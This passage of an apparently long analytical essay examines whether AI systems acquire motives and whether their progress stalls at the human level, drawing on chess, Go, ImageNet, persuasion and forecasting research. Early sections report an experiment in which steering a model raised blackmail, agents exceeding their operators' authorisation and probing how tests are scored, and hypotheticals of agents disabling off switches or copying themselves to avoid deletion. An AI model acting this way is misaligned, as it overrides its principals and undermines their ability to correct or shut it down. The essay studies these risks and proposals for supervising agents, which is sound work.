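Both findings can be true. Suppose a model picks outcome X over Y 80% of the time when X comes first and 40% of the time when X comes second. A researcher who averages the two orders will get 60% and record a preference for X, even though the order strongly affects the answer. Capable models could produce a consistent ranking under one procedure and a different ranking under another. A consistent ranking might also describe what people value, which a model could learn from text without wanting anything.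 The scores are evidence of motives only if they predict what a model does when it can act.

Some experiments do test actions. In the blackmail test by Sofroniew and colleagues, strengthening Claude's "desperate" pattern made blackmail much more common, while strengthening "calm" prevented it. An agent that wanted to survive only to finish its work would have had the same reason to blackmail the manager in both states. So the blackmail probably came at least partly from human motives in the training text, although the researchers produced the large differences artificially.

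In 2026 AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents it had investigated seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored. An agent could have that aim without any human fear or ambition. Knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any test, just as more computers would help Omohundro's chess robot whatever opening it played.

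### A machine without goals

If motives are optional, it should be possible to build a highly capable machine that has none. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one, which they call a Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to understand the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone.

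Such a system could help with research and supervise other machines. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm. If the limit were one in 10,000 and the estimate were one in 1,000, the agent would have to stop.

Even a system built only to predict might acquire an unwanted aim if its training rewarded it for accurate forecasts about events it could influence. A forecast that a bank will fail can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which makes the forecast come true. A system with enough influence could score well by making the world easier to predict. Developers can reduce this risk by training the system on events that have already happened, because no forecast can change them.

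A more practical objection is that users want agents. Someone who needs a flight wants a ticket, not a list of probabilities. A programmer can also easily turn a predictor into an agent by writing a loop that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to produce a result and carries out that action. Suppose the intended result is a delivered cup of coffee, and the predictor accurately estimates a 98% chance of success for a plan that leaves the off switch alone and 100% for one that disconnects it. The loop will then disconnect the switch, although the predictor has no motives of its own.

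A supervising Scientist AI could block that plan, provided the programmer had installed one and specified that tampering with switches counts as harm. A rival company might leave out the supervisor to save money or time. If Bengio and colleagues' design worked, it would show that a machine can understand the world very well without motives of its own, but it would not stop other people from building machines that had them.

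### Inherited motives and acquired motives

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of predicting a machine's behaviour, from the human it was modelled on and from what would help it reach its goals. A brain emulation could fear death before anyone gave it a job, because the original person feared death. AlphaZero learned without human games, so it had no player's ambition to copy. If developers trained a similar system to run a factory for years, it could still learn that it made more goods when nobody could shut it down.

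A language model that learns from human text and then from long tasks could have both kinds of motive, and they might produce the same behaviour. An agent might copy itself to another computer because it learned from stories in which characters try to escape death, or because its work is unfinished. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by assuring the agent that another copy would finish the job equally well. Bostrom notes that software agents, which can copy themselves exactly, need not place much instrumental value on any particular copy. An agent protecting its work should then accept deletion, while one that learned a human fear of death might still resist.

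The distinction also affects what developers should do. Better training data, or the kind of retraining that calmed Gemma, might weaken motives that a model learned from people, but it would not remove a machine's reason to disconnect its off switch in order to finish its job. To do that, developers would have to change the job, for example by making it shorter, penalising interference or rewarding the machine for accepting correction. LeCun, Zador and Pinker are probably right that engineers can leave out the drives that evolution gave to animals, but a coffee robot without them would still need a reason not to disconnect its switch.

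## Whether machine progress slows at the human level

Machines have already passed the best people at several tasks, so we can partly test whether progress slows at the human level by comparing how fast they improved before and after that point. Some also argue that machines are unlikely to pause at the human level because the range of human ability, from the slowest learner to Einstein, is so narrow.

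### The argument from similar brains

The slowest learner's brain has almost the same structure as Einstein's, so the two must be very close in ability compared with the full range of possible minds. A machine that keeps improving should get from one level to the other almost at once. Shortly after being too limited to employ, it would be smarter than any human.

Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, describes and rejects this argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She suggests that the cleverest people may have better copies of a design that everyone shares. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike. Some can do several hundred miles an hour, while others barely crawl because of a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Someone building a first car from scratch might expect it to become as fast as the others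 soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But a broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. A mechanic could mend it in an afternoon, while turning the home-made car into a rocket car might take two centuries.

We should expect such faults in people because harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection takes time to remove them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, people would vary about as much whether a better brain was easy or hard to design. Grace allows that we could learn more from the range of human intelligence if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person.

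One reader thought evolution had produced human minds from those of other mammals without much pressure for intelligence, which would mean little design work was needed. Grace agreed that the conclusion would roughly follow, but asked how anyone knew the pressure had been weak. Another reader suggested that engineers might quickly make better copies of a computer design they already had. Grace replied that a field receiving so much effort was unlikely to have a good design but to have built only broken versions of it.

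Events since 2015 have partly supported the second reader. Most leading language models use the same basic network design, the transformer, and developers have made them more able partly by building larger ones and training them for longer. In Grace's terms, the transformer is a car that goes faster with a bigger engine. But then the pace of progress depends on how quickly companies can pay for larger models and longer training, which has nothing to do with how similar human brains are.

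### How long machines took to pass people

Grace's rebuttal shows that comparing brains is a poor way to measure the human range, but not that the range is wide. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she turned to more direct evidence. AI Impacts later estimated how long machines took to improve from a beginner's level to the level of trained experts or the best people at particular tasks.

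| Task | Start | Top human or expert level | Years | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Another 656 rating points by 2020 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play from the opening by 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | A new version won 89 of 100 games against the old one |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 | Not measured |
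| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below experts | 2016 | About 20 | Not measured |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower gains up to 2020 |

Machines kept improving in every case where the record continues past the human level. Only the photographs show a slowdown near that level. Games also support Grace, since a machine that takes decades to get from beginner to champion has not crossed the human range quickly.

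Chess has the most useful record because players and programs have ratings on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program at about 800, a beginner's rating. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating, so AI Impacts says programs passed the best human players in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, compared with about 43 points a year before then.

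The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the 1957 rating comes from a graph whose source AI Impacts could not find, and programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. Still, a plateau at the human level would be easy to see in these figures.

Steady progress can depend on resources that grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, the same money bought nearly 300 times as much computing by the end of the fourteen years in which chess programs gained those 656 points. Better programming helped too, but if chips had stopped improving in 2006, progress might well have slowed just above the level of the best people, purely by coincidence. AI in general could slow in the same way, because spending on hardware cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year forever. Machines would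 then stay for a while at whatever level they had reached.

In Go, progress sped up around the human level. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind announced a version that had trained only against itself and beat the May version in 89 of 100 games (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). That is a lead of about 360 points on the Elo scale.

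Machine progress at draughts did end, but the game set the limit. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts calls its data on draughts somewhat unreliable. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team showed that each side can force a draw from the starting position.

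### When the test flattens instead of the machine

The slowdown in recognising photographs may be partly an illusion, because error rates cannot fall below zero. In the ImageNet test, a system has five guesses at what a photograph shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best system was wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. The error rate fell by almost 11 percentage points between 2012 and 2015, but after that it could fall by at most another 4.5.

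The blog post *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim because counting how often the error rate halves is a fairer measure than raw scores. By that count, going from 4.5% to 2.25% is as large a step as going from 15% to 7.5%, though it would look small on a graph of raw scores. On a measure of this kind, progress was roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

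The human baselines for ImageNet are also weak. The "beginners" were five people AI Impacts happened to ask, and the 5.1% error rate for a trained person came from one annotator. Few people practise this task, so nobody knows how well a talented and dedicated person would do.

Medical tests can create a plateau in another way. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) describes programs that look for eye damage in photographs of the retina. In 1996 a program caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. By 2016 Google's system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, while the average specialist caught 82% and cleared 95%. Johnson says the programs took about ten years to reach expert level, although her dates are twenty years apart.

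The correct answer in these studies is usually whatever a group of experts agreed on, so a program that noticed early damage they had all missed would lose marks. Its measured performance would therefore level off at the experts' level even if the program kept improving.

### Recent progress on harder tests

People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how AI systems cope with unfamiliar interactive problems. The best model scored 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So the best score rose about 30 points in four months and slightly more in the next six weeks. The models came from different companies, but their scores show no sign of a slowdown as they rose.

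These scores come from a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that managed the model's context using features designed by OpenAI. The same model could appear well below human level or equal to it, depending on the harness. If models had stayed at 62.7% for a year, researchers would have needed to check whether the harness was limiting their scores.

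Scores on mathematics tests have risen too. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems published by Epoch AI, a research organisation. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores are for different sets, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in a test's key create a false ceiling, because a model that solved every problem correctly would still lose marks.

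Once models score near the maximum on a test, researchers can learn more only from work that nobody has done before. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in a single batch, many with proofs a computer can check. OpenAI published 722 of them on 6 October 2026 and cautioned that the others could contain errors. Genewein and colleagues also cite AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Programmers could have done the translation too, so it is evidence of speed more than of greater ability.

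### Research and other work without a score

AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A test of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

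These are only two cases, and the authors may have been hard to satisfy because they had their own answers in mind. Newer models have since come out. But the result matters because research is the work that would let machines improve themselves. Unlike solving a problem with a known answer, research requires deciding which experiment is worth running and whether the results support the conclusion.

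In the Asterisk discussion *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. He said progress of this sort would count against his view, and strongly so if systems that learned from games could apply what they learned to much more open-ended tasks. He also warned against relying on narrow yes-or-no predictions, and would prefer to judge a whole outlook by many indicators together. By that standard, the results in mathematics count somewhat against his view, and the two rejected research projects support it.

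Records of progress overrepresent tasks with clear scores. AI Impacts could date when machines crossed the human range in chess because chess has ratings, but nobody has a similar record for running a school or comforting a patient. Clear scores also make a task easier to train for, so machines have probably improved faster on the tasks we can measure than on the rest.

A machine can also surpass people at many separate tasks without doing a whole job better than they do. Suppose a project has twenty steps that must all go right, and a machine gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will complete only 36% of projects. If it improves to 99% on each step, it will complete 82%. A graph of its scores on single steps would look almost flat, even though it completed more than twice as many projects.

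Uneven abilities also make it hard to say when machines have passed people. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, notes that any machine with the full set of human skills would be far better than people at arithmetic. Machines judged by their weakest skill may seem to have been stuck below the human level for years, even if their average skill seems to have passed it long ago.

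### Whether people are already near the limit in persuasion

Machines could also stop near the human level at a task because hardly any improvement is possible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think that in many important areas chance determines so much of the outcome that trained people already do about as well as possible. They call the remaining error "irreducible error". In their view, few real tasks reward calculating faster than a person can, as chess does.

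In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, claims that both predictions are already failing. It also offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample to the emphasis on speed. It puts people's best accuracy at about 40% and AlphaFold's at about 90%, and argues that a lack of speed was not what had held people back. Before AlphaFold, someone might have mistaken 40% for the highest accuracy possible.

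Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about fourteen minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

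The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

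| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by 13 or 14 points, depending on the study. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Forty-three of the debaters were then coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards but were not significantly more persuasive, so eight hours of learning from the AI was not enough for them to catch up with it.

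Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. At that rate, they would have needed more than eight minutes to write a message as long as the AI's. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and at the same pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

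That result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Per word, the best debaters may be about as persuasive as current AI, and perhaps not far from the limit of persuasiveness. But the result counts against their claim that superhuman speed rarely matters, because nobody makes a machine write slowly outside an experiment. People might narrow the gap with simple tools, such as pasting in paragraphs they had written beforehand, which the experiments did not allow.

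Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's advantage did not come from being right more often. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

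None of this tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, though the fourth experiment came closest. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly.

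A proper test would require asking people to do something they clearly should refuse, which is hard to do ethically. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbots. These cases are very serious, but they don't show whether the chatbot persuaded anyone, or did so better than a person could. The narrow prediction about self-interest therefore remains untested, but the broader idea that people are near the limit of persuasive ability now looks wrong for text conversations.

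### Whether people are already near the limit in forecasting

Forecasting is a better test of irreducible error because it has a standard measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is

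*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Skill can reduce only the second part. For events with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. Once forecasters are this good, knowing the chances perfectly would improve their scores very little.

But what counts as chance depends partly on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone who understands how each region is changing may give the same candidate 95%. A machine that could read every local newspaper might therefore reduce some of the error that people regard as irreducible.

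Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses how much forecasting can still improve. Scott Alexander wrote it in reply to Daniel Reeves, who thinks AI may level off at or just above the level of the best people. A 2010 study that Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on box-office revenue.

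Alexander answers that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. In football, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than always saying 50%. On questions mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters at the website Metaculus do 0.13 better, which is about three times the improvement that the football results would suggest is possible.

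Alexander compares people with machines on a scale where the average person scores about 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at about 30, professional human forecasters at 35, and the best human team at 40 to 50. He warns that all these numbers are approximate and some are guesses. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute also finds AI ahead of the typical member of the public but about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute expects AI to draw level with them by mid-2027 if recent progress continues in a straight line.

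So the prediction about forecasting has not failed yet. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of the professionals, so catching up with them would not refute it. They were also thinking of teams of people using software, who are harder to beat than one professional.

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will eventually go far beyond the best forecasters. He estimates the highest score it could reach by assuming that its lead will resemble an earlier one, such as the best team's lead over ordinary professionals or chess programs' lead over grandmasters. His estimates range from 56 to 85. He calculates that for events that happened after skilled people gave them a 50% chance, such an AI would have given an average chance of between 54% and 62%.

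An advantage of four percentage points could be valuable to a government or an investor, but it is far smaller than the gap in chess. Both sides might claim to have been right, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. The years after AI catches up with the professionals should be more informative. If its forecasts remain only as accurate as theirs while its other abilities keep improving, people were probably close to the limit.
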